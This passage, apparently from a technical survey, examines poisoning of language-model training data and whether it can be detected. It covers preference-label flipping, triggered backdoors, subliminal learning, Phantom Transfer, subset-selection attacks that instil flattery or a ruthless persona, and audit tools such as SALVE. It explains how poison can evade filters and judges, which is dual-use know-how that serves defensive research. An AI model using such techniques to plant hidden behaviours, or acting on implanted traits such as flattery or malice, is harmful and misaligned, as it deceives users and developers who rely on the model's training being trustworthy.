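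Discarding everything the checker flags is also less attractive here than with other kinds of poison. It would remove a quarter of the data and leave only labels the checker agrees with, so a model trained on the rest would learn the checker's preferences more than the raters'. A developer who was happy with that could ignore the original labels and have the checker label every pair, which would also remove the flips.

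Even without having to find the individual labels, a scanner would have trouble telling that somebody had tampered with the dataset. In the clean version, the checker would disagree with about 2,500 labels, with a standard deviation of 43 if the disagreements are independent. The attack would raise the expected number to 2,550, an increase of little more than one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. The developer would also need to know the normal rate of disagreement very precisely, and it varies by several percentage points between real datasets.

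Flipped labels are easier to find when a model gave the original labels. If the dataset's publisher names the model and its instructions, a developer can run the same comparison again. If only 2% of the 9,900 honest labels came out differently the second time, the check would flag 198 honest labels along with the 100 flipped ones, for a precision of 34%. The check would not help against an attacker who left the labels alone and chose which genuine pairs to include.

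### Early attacks on preference data

Early experiments often changed more than the labels. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied backdoors that make a model comply with any kind of harmful request. Kusaka and colleagues class this attack among those that replace or add text in preference data. A filter can look for traces of such attacks, like a repeated trigger.

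*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison, testing 22 models with two types of attack in eight scenarios. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effect of size varied between model families. The attack's effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data (a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale), so there is no obvious threshold below which poison is harmless. The planted behavior could also appear in response to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a list of the triggers in a dataset might not include every trigger that works.

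*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the PoisonBench training procedure to two models. In each run, 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make the model express a negative view of AI when a related subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The attack success rate rose for both models, and their scores on an ordinary benchmark still improved.

The attack was less effective than it first appeared. The models learned to give the poisoned answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but they wrote such answers themselves less often than that preference would suggest.

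### How few flips can matter

Kusaka and colleagues studied attacks that change only the labels. They started with an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels, then calculated whether fewer flips could have the same effect. They trained three models with DPO on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs). The table shows how much longer the attacked models' answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

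| Dataset and model | Increase in length with 5% flipped | Reduced share flipped | Increase in length with reduced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |

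The reduced attacks used 8 to 30% fewer flips and still lengthened the answers in every case, though by less than before on HH-RLHF. In HH-RLHF, 3.5% is about 5,600 labels, which is probably more than one dishonest annotator would supply. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the researchers could not reduce the number of flips.

They explain the difference by comparing the number of pairs with the number of features, which are the values a model uses to represent an answer. When there are many more pairs than features, the labels overlap in what they teach, and different sets of labels can produce the same reward model. A scanner therefore can't determine which labels are wrong just from knowing what an attacker wants. The theory assumes that the attacker knows how the reward model represents answers and that training finds the best possible rewards. It also assumes that the attacker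 can adjust the probability of each label continuously, whereas a real label is one bit.

A length bias might be visible in the dataset as a whole. If all of the original 8,040 flips in HH-RLHF favored the longer answer, the share of pairs won by the longer answer would rise by five percentage points. A developer with good reference data could detect that, but only if they thought to check length. Kusaka and colleagues did not test such a check, but they report that earlier label-flipping studies found existing defenses of limited use.

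In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested a much smaller case. They flipped seven labels in 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of comparisons drawn from Reddit, and trained a log-linear model on them. This is a simple model with fixed features, so training only adjusts their weights. They measured how far apart two models were by adding up the differences between the probabilities the models give to answers. By this measure, the poisoned model differed from the cleanly trained model by 0.224 and from the attacker's intended model by only about 0.012.

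Seven flipped labels were enough to change what the model learned, but they made up 14% of the data. The researchers also chose the target because seven flips could reach it, so the test does not show how often an attacker could succeed with a target chosen in advance.

Yang and colleagues also proved limits on what flips can do to such a model. The number of flips *K* needed to reach a target exactly satisfies

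$$K\ge\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

where *g* is the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target weights, ‖*g*‖<sub>2</sub> is its length, and *β* is the same number as in the DPO loss. The length of *g* measures how strongly the honest data would push the model away from the target. The stronger this push, the more labels the attacker must flip. A developer could use results of this kind to show that no set of, say, 50 flips could produce a particular model. This would not require finding a single flipped label, but the developer would have to specify which model to rule out and have a clean version of the data for the calculation.

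### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom, but may need many of them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on how many added pairs it takes to turn a model into one the attacker has chosen. Under the paper's assumptions, that many pairs is always enough. The bounds grow roughly in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, because the added pairs have to outweigh the clean ones.

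This result is an upper bound, so it does not rule out an attack that uses fewer poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues overstate it when they summarize it as showing that the attacker needs numerous poisoned pairs. Nika and colleagues do give a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean pairs, so for a large dataset it can fall below zero and rule out nothing. The attacker might even need no poison, if the clean data already led to the model the attacker wants.

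The result is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, because honest examples without the trigger do little to oppose a backdoor. The attacker in the theoretical analysis wants to control the model's answers to all requests, so the honest data counteracts the poison. The theory also covers only simple models, and the researchers left label flipping to future work.

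### Training that tolerates wrong labels

If a developer can't find the wrong labels, it may be enough to limit the harm they do. Xu and colleagues designed a version of DPO that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label and *ε* is the estimated chance that the label is flipped. If *ε* is 0, this is ordinary DPO. If *ε* is 0.5, the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 the training treats the label as reversed. A second, much smaller model estimates *ε* from features of the two answers, and the training alternates between the two models.

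The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after removing pairs whose answers had similar scores. They then flipped labels according to a simulated pattern and measured how often each trained model favored the better answer in clean test pairs. With 20% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.80% accuracy with the method and 73.89% with ordinary DPO. With 40% flipped, it still reached 78.87% with the method, but fell to 64.96% with ordinary DPO.

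The small model also worked as a label scanner. Its estimates clearly separated flipped labels from unflipped ones, which the checker in the earlier example could not do. It succeeded because the simulated flips followed a pattern in the text, based on features such as answer length, which the small model also used. This may be realistic for careless annotators, who could make more mistakes with long answers. Xu and colleagues mention malicious changes as another source of wrong labels but did not test any. An attacker's flips might follow no pattern that the small model can learn, and the method is proven to recover the clean result only when the estimates of *ε* are accurate.

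### Random mistakes and chosen flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai trained log-linear models on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, and compared random flips with flips chosen to push the model toward a target.

One of the methods they tested was an existing correction for random mistakes. It replaces the loss for each pair with

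$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where *ℓ*(*w*) is the DPO loss with the label as given, *ℓ*(−*w*) is the loss with the label reversed, and *ε* is now the overall share of wrong labels. If every label has the same independent chance *ε* of being wrong, the mistakes cancel out on average and leave the loss for clean data.

The paper's own method, trimming, removes the pairs whose labels would have the greatest effect if flipped, without trying to detect whether anyone has flipped them. The paper also tests a penalty that keeps the model's weights close to their starting values. The table shows how far each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differ from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities.

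| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random mistakes | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.118 |

Wrong labels chosen by an attacker did about seven times as much damage to ordinary DPO as the same number of random flips. The correction removed three quarters of the damage from random flips but made the targeted attack almost four times worse. A developer who used it because preference data is noisy could become more vulnerable to tampering.

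Trimming alone did not help against the targeted attack, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also removed many useful honest ones. It did much better against a different attack, which flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Most of the protection against the targeted flips came from the penalty, but even with no flips, the penalty moved the model further from the clean result than random flips moved ordinary DPO.

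Yang and colleagues proved that their methods limit the damage from any set of flipped labels up to a given number. However, the developer has to know that number, and the proofs cover only log-linear models. In tests on three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20 to 30% of the labels were wrong, but they describe the 30% attack as a severe stress test. At lower rates, the defense's side effects could outweigh the harm from the attack. If a developer is worried about 100 flipped labels in 10,000, the defense might well change the model more than the attack would.

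## Can a dataset be poisoned when no single example is?

Researchers have changed models' behavior with datasets that contain no altered examples. Every example in such a dataset can be correct, harmless and apparently unrelated to the behavior, so a scanner that judges examples one at a time has almost nothing to find. By contrast, an attacker who flips 100 preference labels leaves 100 altered labels in the dataset, even if nobody can tell which ones they are.

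### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the teacher's favorite more often than it had before fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a typical answer from a student trained on lists like "845, 778, 982". *Nature* has since published the study, according to Sina's *没人教AI会自己偷偷学坏，潜意识学习威胁网络安全* (2026), a Chinese news report.

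The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that in the number experiments, a filter for badly formatted answers removed 23 to 38% of the data. The trait still passed through the rest.

The teacher's preference slightly changes the probability of each number it writes. At most points in a list, teachers with different favorite animals would write the same next token. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer depends mainly on the few points where they would differ, since leaving those tokens out of training removes most of the effect. A developer who has only the numbers can't locate these points without knowing which teachers to compare.

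At first, subliminal learning seemed a minor threat because it worked reliably only if the teacher and the student came from the same base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. An attacker would therefore have to guess which model a developer was going to train.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found a stronger effect when they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, instead of using LoRA. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

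### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. Their attack, Phantom Transfer (February 2026, later revised), works even if the teacher and student are unrelated models. The teacher had a hidden bias toward Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and it wrote short answers to the requests in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples. The researchers deleted every answer in which keyword patterns or a language model detected the target. In the pro-UK dataset, one remaining answer describes an API as "A software intermediary", and another converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

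They trained four models on the data and asked each, in 50 different wordings, for its favorite religion, leader or country. The models named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers did, in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The strength of the effect varied a lot. In a test with three more models, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%. After clean training, none of the three ever named him.

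The table shows what share of each dataset a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge flagged, each in a basic and an informed version. The basic word-frequency filter compared the dataset with ordinary Alpaca answers, and the informed one compared it with a clean copy of the same dataset. The basic judge picked out suspicious themes and then looked for examples that matched them. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the target.

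| Dataset | Word frequency, basic | Word frequency, informed | Judge, basic | Judge, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Pro-Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Pro-Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Pro-UK | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Clean short answers | 3.6% | not given | 7.8% | not given |
| Poisoned examples with a rare string | 100% | not given | 100% | not given |

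The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught every example of a backdoor triggered by a rare string, but no filter flagged more than 6% of any Phantom Transfer dataset. The basic word-frequency filter flagged nearly as many clean answers as poisoned ones, often because of code formatting. The basic judge flagged a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one.

The judges' scores were low partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove every answer it flagged as showing a liking for the target. The informed judge was therefore looking for what the model had missed the first time. The test is still fair, because an attacker could filter the data the same way, just as a malware author can try a package on public scanners before uploading it. But malware that passes still has to contain working code, whereas the trait survived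 the removal of everything the judge could recognize.

A judge can do much better when each example contains something it can be told to look for. In another control test, Draganov and colleagues hid messages in the answers to 1,035 multiple-choice questions and mixed them with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge that knew the code removed every altered example and no ordinary one. An informed judge also caught every example in a dataset about Israeli dishes that was designed to change a model's wider behavior. A word-frequency filter caught none of them.

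### Training on the filtered data

Even a weak filter might remove enough poison to stop an attack, so Draganov and colleagues trained new models on the filtered datasets. They also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The next table shows how often the models then named the target. The first column of results is a control in which the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Model and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
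|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge. It lowered the average from 58% to 51%, but paraphrasing lowered it to 36% and cut one attack from 78% to 24%. Paraphrasing wasn't reliable, though, because when the UK was the target, GPT-4.1 Mini named it more often after paraphrasing than before.

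In one answer that the judge removed, a list of things people forget to buy for a party, the trace of the target was "bin liners", a British term that the paraphrase changed to "trash bags". An honest British writer would also have written "bin liners", so the phrase is poor evidence that any one example is poisoned. It may still contribute to the effect if hundreds of answers favour British wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between wording and subjects early in training, which would explain why the trait passes between unrelated models, but they have not identified the features responsible.

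How strongly a text expresses a trait is also a poor guide to how well it passes the trait on. In another test, the researchers did not instruct the teacher but pushed its internal activity toward the target, and they left the answers unfiltered. These answers openly praised the target, yet in most cases they affected the students less than the filtered answers did. The researchers call this result confusing.

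They also trained a classifier on real poison for all four targets, an advantage no ordinary developer would have. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers discarded everything it didn't label as clean, the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 59% to 0%. The other three attacks still worked, at 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the UK.

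Four more filters turned each example into an embedding and looked for unusual points or clusters. None stopped an attack. However, these methods are designed to find a minority of poisoned examples in mostly clean data, and every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher.

### How far the result goes

A developer could train on wholly poisoned data by downloading one dataset from an attacker and using nothing else. Most of the recipes described earlier mix many sources, which probably weakens the attack. When Draganov and colleagues added clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poison. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poison. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended instead on the number of poisoned examples, and the share hardly mattered. If 52,000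 poisoned examples went into the Amazon team's mixture of 9 million, they would make up about 0.6% of it and might have little effect.

The attack's success also depends on the kind of request that the poisoned answers respond to. The student named the target in more than half of its answers when its training data included 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, but in less than 20% when the 5,000 answered more restricted requests. An attacker can't be sure which targets will work, either. In a test with 30 public figures, many attacks succeeded and others had little or no effect, for no obvious reason.

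The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but the study didn't formally test whether people could spot the poison. A reviewer who read several hundred answers in a row might notice British spelling or a devout tone that a judge would miss in a single answer. All the datasets consisted of very short answers, which can contain fewer clues than longer ones.

Questioning the finished models was more informative than filtering the data. A language model that read their answers to direct questions flagged models with the ordinary pro-Reagan attack as suspicious in every evaluation, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of evaluations. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective against a version of the attack in which the model favored Catholicism only when a question mentioned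 Reagan.

### Genuine examples, chosen for a purpose

In Phantom Transfer, a biased model wrote the answers, so a developer who knew the dataset's creator would at least have reason to be suspicious. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) passed on traits without writing new examples or changing labels. They used a language model to choose a subset of pairs from public preference datasets. Models trained on that subset acquired the chosen trait, such as a liking for an animal, a ruthless persona, or a habit of answering in Spanish even though all of the examples were in English. The same subset worked on models from different families.

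Every pair in such a subset comes from real data, though the procedure shortens the answers. Hu and colleagues, who followed it, kept only 20 tokens of each answer. Because the attacker only removes data, a program that compared the pairs with the public originals would find the same requests, the same labels and parts of the same answers.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many weak correlations. Training a model on almost any pair, whatever its subject, makes a given trait very slightly more or less likely. In an ordinary dataset these influences mostly cancel out, but in the selected subset most of them are in the same direction.

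Selection can shift a dataset toward a trait without being detectable in any single pair. Suppose each pair's influence on the trait varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and selection raises the average from 0 to 0.03. A selected pair then favors the trait 51.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an unselected pair, so checking one pair reveals almost nothing. Over 10,000 selected pairs, the influences add up to about 300, while without selection the total would typically be within 100 of zero.

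Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, stress that the training brings out tendencies the student already had, and that the models are not sending each other secret messages in code. They conclude that an audit has to consider the combined effect of a dataset's examples, because a language model that reads only a few at a time may detect nothing unusual.

Selecting which data to train on can change a model's behavior even if no model produced the data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note from November 2026, Long and Paulo trained models on truly random numbers and changed the models' stated favorite animal by excluding some of the numbers. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe, so nobody could compile a general list of suspicious ones.

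A trait can also pass through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote all its own training answers, and a judging model with a hidden trait only scored them. The student still picked up the trait. A scanner would find the judge's ratings but no text written by it. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student, so the effect currently has the same limit as early subliminal learning.

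### Searching for the hidden instruction

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues at Stanford published SALVE, their method for examining a dataset as a whole. It looks for a written instruction that would make a model produce answers like the ones in the dataset.

SALVE replaces a model's usual instructions with a block of adjustable numbers. It tunes them until the model predicts the dataset's answers as well as possible, without changing the model's weights. It then prompts the model to state its instructions in words. The replies are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that help the model predict the data best.

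The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. In 18 of the 20 runs, it produced an instruction that named the right animal. One instruction recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The model's average loss on the numbers was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction and 0.437 with SALVE's, so the recovered instructions reduced the loss by about three quarters as much as the real ones.

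For comparison, the researchers showed another language model examples from the datasets and had it propose instructions over many rounds. It never named an animal in 20 runs. Its best attempt for the cat data described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", and a person reading the lists would probably give a similar description.

### Why the instruction can be recovered

Hu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a dataset of this kind is enough to identify the instruction behind it. Suppose a model wrote the data while following one instruction, and someone measures how well the same model predicts the data under a different instruction. Its average loss has two parts. One is the randomness in the original answers, which no instruction can remove. The other is a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities under the two instructions, and it is zero only if all the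 probabilities match. Two different instructions practically always lead to at least slightly different probabilities, so the real instruction is the only one with the lowest possible loss.

The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a searcher who has the teacher's model. It also doesn't show how to find the best instruction among the enormous number of possible texts. SALVE finds only an approximate answer, but the experiments show that this can be good enough even with 10,000 filtered examples.

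SALVE also identified the teacher's preferred animal from datasets that had no visible effect on the student. Two Llama models hardly changed when the researchers trained them on these numbers in the usual way, but when the researchers trained them differently, the preference appeared in their answers too. SALVE can therefore detect a problem in a dataset that training a single test model would miss.

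When the researchers diluted the biased numbers with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of biased data at which the student's preference began to rise. This is encouraging because a developer mostly needs to detect poison that is strong enough to work.

### Results on real preference pairs

The researchers then repeated the selection attack. From 740,000 genuine preference pairs, they chose 25,000 to encourage flattery and another 25,000 to encourage malicious behavior, and confirmed that each subset had the intended effect. They ran SALVE three times on each subset with each of five models. A separate language model read each recovered text and made five guesses about what the dataset would teach. The score was the share of ten attempts in which at least one guess was right.

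The average score was 0.62 for flattery and 0.74 for malice. On 25,000 pairs chosen at random, nearly all scores were zero, and the highest was 0.4 for flattery, from a run in which SALVE had recovered no text. The guessing model apparently guesses flattery even without evidence, so a modest score for such a common fault means little.

Single runs could be misleading. Five of the 15 runs on the flattery data scored 0.1 or less, and one of them produced an instruction to be mean. Other texts were partly gibberish or contained invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates. A developer would need to run SALVE several times, with more than one model, and look for what the results have in common.

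SALVE was much less effective when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it. Only 22 of 108 runs then named the animal. In another 36, a text naming it was among the candidates, but the search selected another, usually because a more generic instruction predicted the data better. There was no real instruction to recover, and a few sentences may not describe everything that training can change.

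All the datasets in the study were built to have a hidden effect, and most had one clear trait. A model learns many things from a real dataset, and SALVE may report only the most prominent. The experiments also didn't include the Phantom Transfer datasets, in which the most obvious instruction to recover would be to keep answers short.

### Judging the dataset as a whole

Checking examples one at a time can waste a lot of evidence, as the classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained shows. Suppose it labels 30% of the examples in a pro-UK dataset as pro-UK, and 20% of those in a clean one. The labels would be nearly useless for deciding which examples to delete. But in a sample of 1,000 examples, the classifier would label about 300 as pro-UK instead of 200. That difference is almost eight standard deviations, so the classifier could easily tell the two datasets apart. Building the classifier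 would still require real poison for the same target.

A reviewer would see far fewer false alarms this way. A filter that flagged 1% of clean examples would give the Amazon team about 90,000 examples to check. SALVE would give it 17 short texts, one for each source dataset, or a few dozen with repeated runs.

A malware scanner can identify the infected file, so a registry can remove it and keep the rest. But if the harm comes from 25,000 genuine pairs together, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and the developer would have to reject the whole subset or draw a new one at random from the original dataset.

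The result also applies only to the exact collection tested. A file that contains malware still contains it when copied into another package, so its signature remains useful. But a harmless dataset can have a harmful subset, and mixing a poisoned dataset with enough clean data may make it harmless. A developer would therefore have to test the final mixture, after all filtering and sampling, even if a hub had approved every source.

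Someone also has to decide whether a recovered instruction is a bad sign. One instruction SALVE recovered from the flattery data is to be polite and enthusiastic and never say no. SALVE might recover a similar instruction from honest data, such as conversations a company had collected from its best customer service staff.

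## Is data poisoning inspectable even in principle?

A scan for poison can fail because the tool is crude, which better tools may fix, or because the dataset doesn't contain the information needed to identify the poison. Theoretical results on detection seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from researchers using the term differently. One group calls backdoor triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from ordinary features of the data, while another proves that all effective poisoning is detectable.

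### Three meanings of detection

Someone inspecting a dataset may want to know whether a particular example is poison, whether anyone has tampered with the dataset, or whether a model trained on it will misbehave, and the answers can differ. An attacker can tamper with a dataset by flipping 100 preference labels and have no effect on the model's behavior. If a company collects recipes from fans of one restaurant chain, a model trained on them may promote the chain everywhere, even though nobody tampered with the data. Genuine preference pairs can together teach a model to flatter people even if no single pair is the cause.

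Whether a training example is poison depends on someone's intentions. A developer who can say what counts as misbehavior can train the model and test for it without knowing those intentions.

### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can detect backdoor triggers without making assumptions. Statisticians have long known how to find bad points in a dataset, but their guarantees depend on knowing roughly what good points look like. For example, if adult heights follow a bell curve, a recorded height of four meters is clearly an error. Nobody has a comparable description of all unpoisoned photographs, and unpoisoned text is probably no easier to describe.

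The researchers illustrate this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. First, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label other pictures as cats when the researchers added a hat. An unpoisoned collection could easily contain cats in hats, so a detector that flagged every such picture would flag unpoisoned ones too. The pasted hats were only "at least somewhat realistic", and a program might have found traces of the editing. But the researchers point out that more careful editing, or an image generator, could make the pictures more convincing.

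In the other example, nobody altered the data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and classifiers trained on it respond so strongly to the ball that adding one to a picture of something else can change their prediction to "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Anyone could exploit these weaknesses as they would a planted trigger. A scanner that looks for tampering should therefore pass ImageNet, even though one that looks for exploitable patterns should flag it.

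The paper's case for indistinguishability consists of these examples and of definitions under which a trigger counts as a feature. The paper does not prove that every detector must fail, and its formal proofs concern when its own detector succeeds. The argument is still convincing for a program with no information about honest data, which has no basis for attributing the hats to an attacker rather than to the cats' owners. It leaves open how much a detector can achieve with modest assumptions about honest data, which developers always have. For example, even without a complete theory of English, they can doubt that honest writers would put the same invented word in 100 film reviews.

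### What existing defenses take for granted

If every detector relies on an assumption, an attacker can try to violate that assumption while keeping the attack effective. Khaddaj and colleagues review the main defenses for image classifiers and find such a weakness in each.

Many defenses rely on clean and poisoned examples forming separate groups in a neural network's internal representation, so that a program can find the smaller group. These defenses work against a wide range of attacks, but an attacker who knows about them can design poison that doesn't form a separate group. The embedding filters that failed against Phantom Transfer also relied on finding outliers and clusters.

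Other defenses assume that the trigger has a certain shape or size, for example that it changes only a small part of the picture. A hat used as a trigger violates that assumption because it is large, yet it still looks natural. In text, the ONION filter assumes that the trigger is a word that doesn't fit its sentence, and a Biblical writing style used as a trigger violates that too. Assuming a minimum trigger size would not help much either. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simplified kind of backdoor that the smallest change that works depends on the clean data and can be arbitrarily small in some cases.

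A defense can also rely on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. This is plausible when the poison is mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "bird", but clean-label attacks can violate it because a correctly labeled bird with a trigger still helps the model learn to recognize birds. In one test by Khaddaj and colleagues, 10% of the training pictures were clean-label poison. The classifier recognized 52% of pictures containing the trigger with no defense, 71% with a defense that relies on this assumption, and 85% with the researchers' own method.

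Certified training can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples won't change a model's answers. It assumes the model can learn well from patterns that each occur in more examples than the attacker can poison. Real datasets contain many useful patterns that occur only a few times, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the developer accepts a less accurate model.

Malware scanners also rely on assumptions, but some of these are hard for an attacker to violate. For example, a program can't steal a password file without reading it. Most of the assumptions above about poisoning describe how attacks have usually looked, and an attack that violates them can still work.

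### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore looked for an assumption tied to the attack's success. They propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears. Suppose that *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*) measures how reliably models give the dataset's label for inputs with feature *φ*, averaged over many models whose training data contained exactly *k* examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

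$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

or the improvement from one more example. A single extra photograph of a rare dog breed can make a model much better at recognizing the breed, while another photograph with grass in it changes very little.

Any backdoor that works must be strong at some point. Models ignore the trigger when the training data contains no poisoned examples and respond to it when the data contains all *p* of them, so the response must rise quickly somewhere in between. The assumption is that when a fraction *α* of these examples is in the training data, the trigger is stronger than every other feature *φ* that occurs in equally many examples:

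$$s_{\mathrm{trigger}}(\alpha p)\ge\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p),\qquad \delta>0$$

If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and the researchers argue that a defense would then have no basis for singling out the planted one. The detector therefore looks for whatever feature someone could most easily exploit, whether or not an attacker planted it. In ImageNet, it might well flag unpoisoned pictures of tennis balls.

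To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack they tested. They used the results to estimate how much each training picture influenced the models' answers on every other picture. A program then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another, using an approximate method because an exact search would have taken far too long. The researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one case). Before the removal, the classifiers correctly labeled between 11% and 76% of pictures containing the trigger, depending on the attack. Afterward, they correctly labeled 83 to 85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

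The assumption failed at first in one of the eight tests, in which 5% of the pictures were poisoned. A random half of the dataset already contained so much poison that one more poisoned picture made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers could see the problem only because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a developer would not know.

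Training 100,000 large language models to check one dataset would be too expensive for anyone, though there may be cheaper ways to estimate each training example's influence. The assumption that poison creates a strong feature also suits poison that works through one strong cue. When a model learns flattery from 25,000 genuine preference pairs, each pair probably has only a tiny influence, and there may be no strong feature to find.

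### When a poisoned dataset is identical to an honest one

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves an impossibility result in control theory. It considers controllers that learn to operate a machine from records of its past inputs and sensor readings, where an attacker can change some of the stored readings. It shows that an honest record of one machine can be identical to a poisoned record of another.

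A poisoned record can be identical to an unaltered one. Suppose machines A and B are the same except that one sensor on B gives readings twice as high. If an attacker halves that sensor's stored readings, B's record becomes exactly what A would have produced. A program that examines only the record must give both the same verdict, so if it passes the unaltered record, it also passes the poisoned one.

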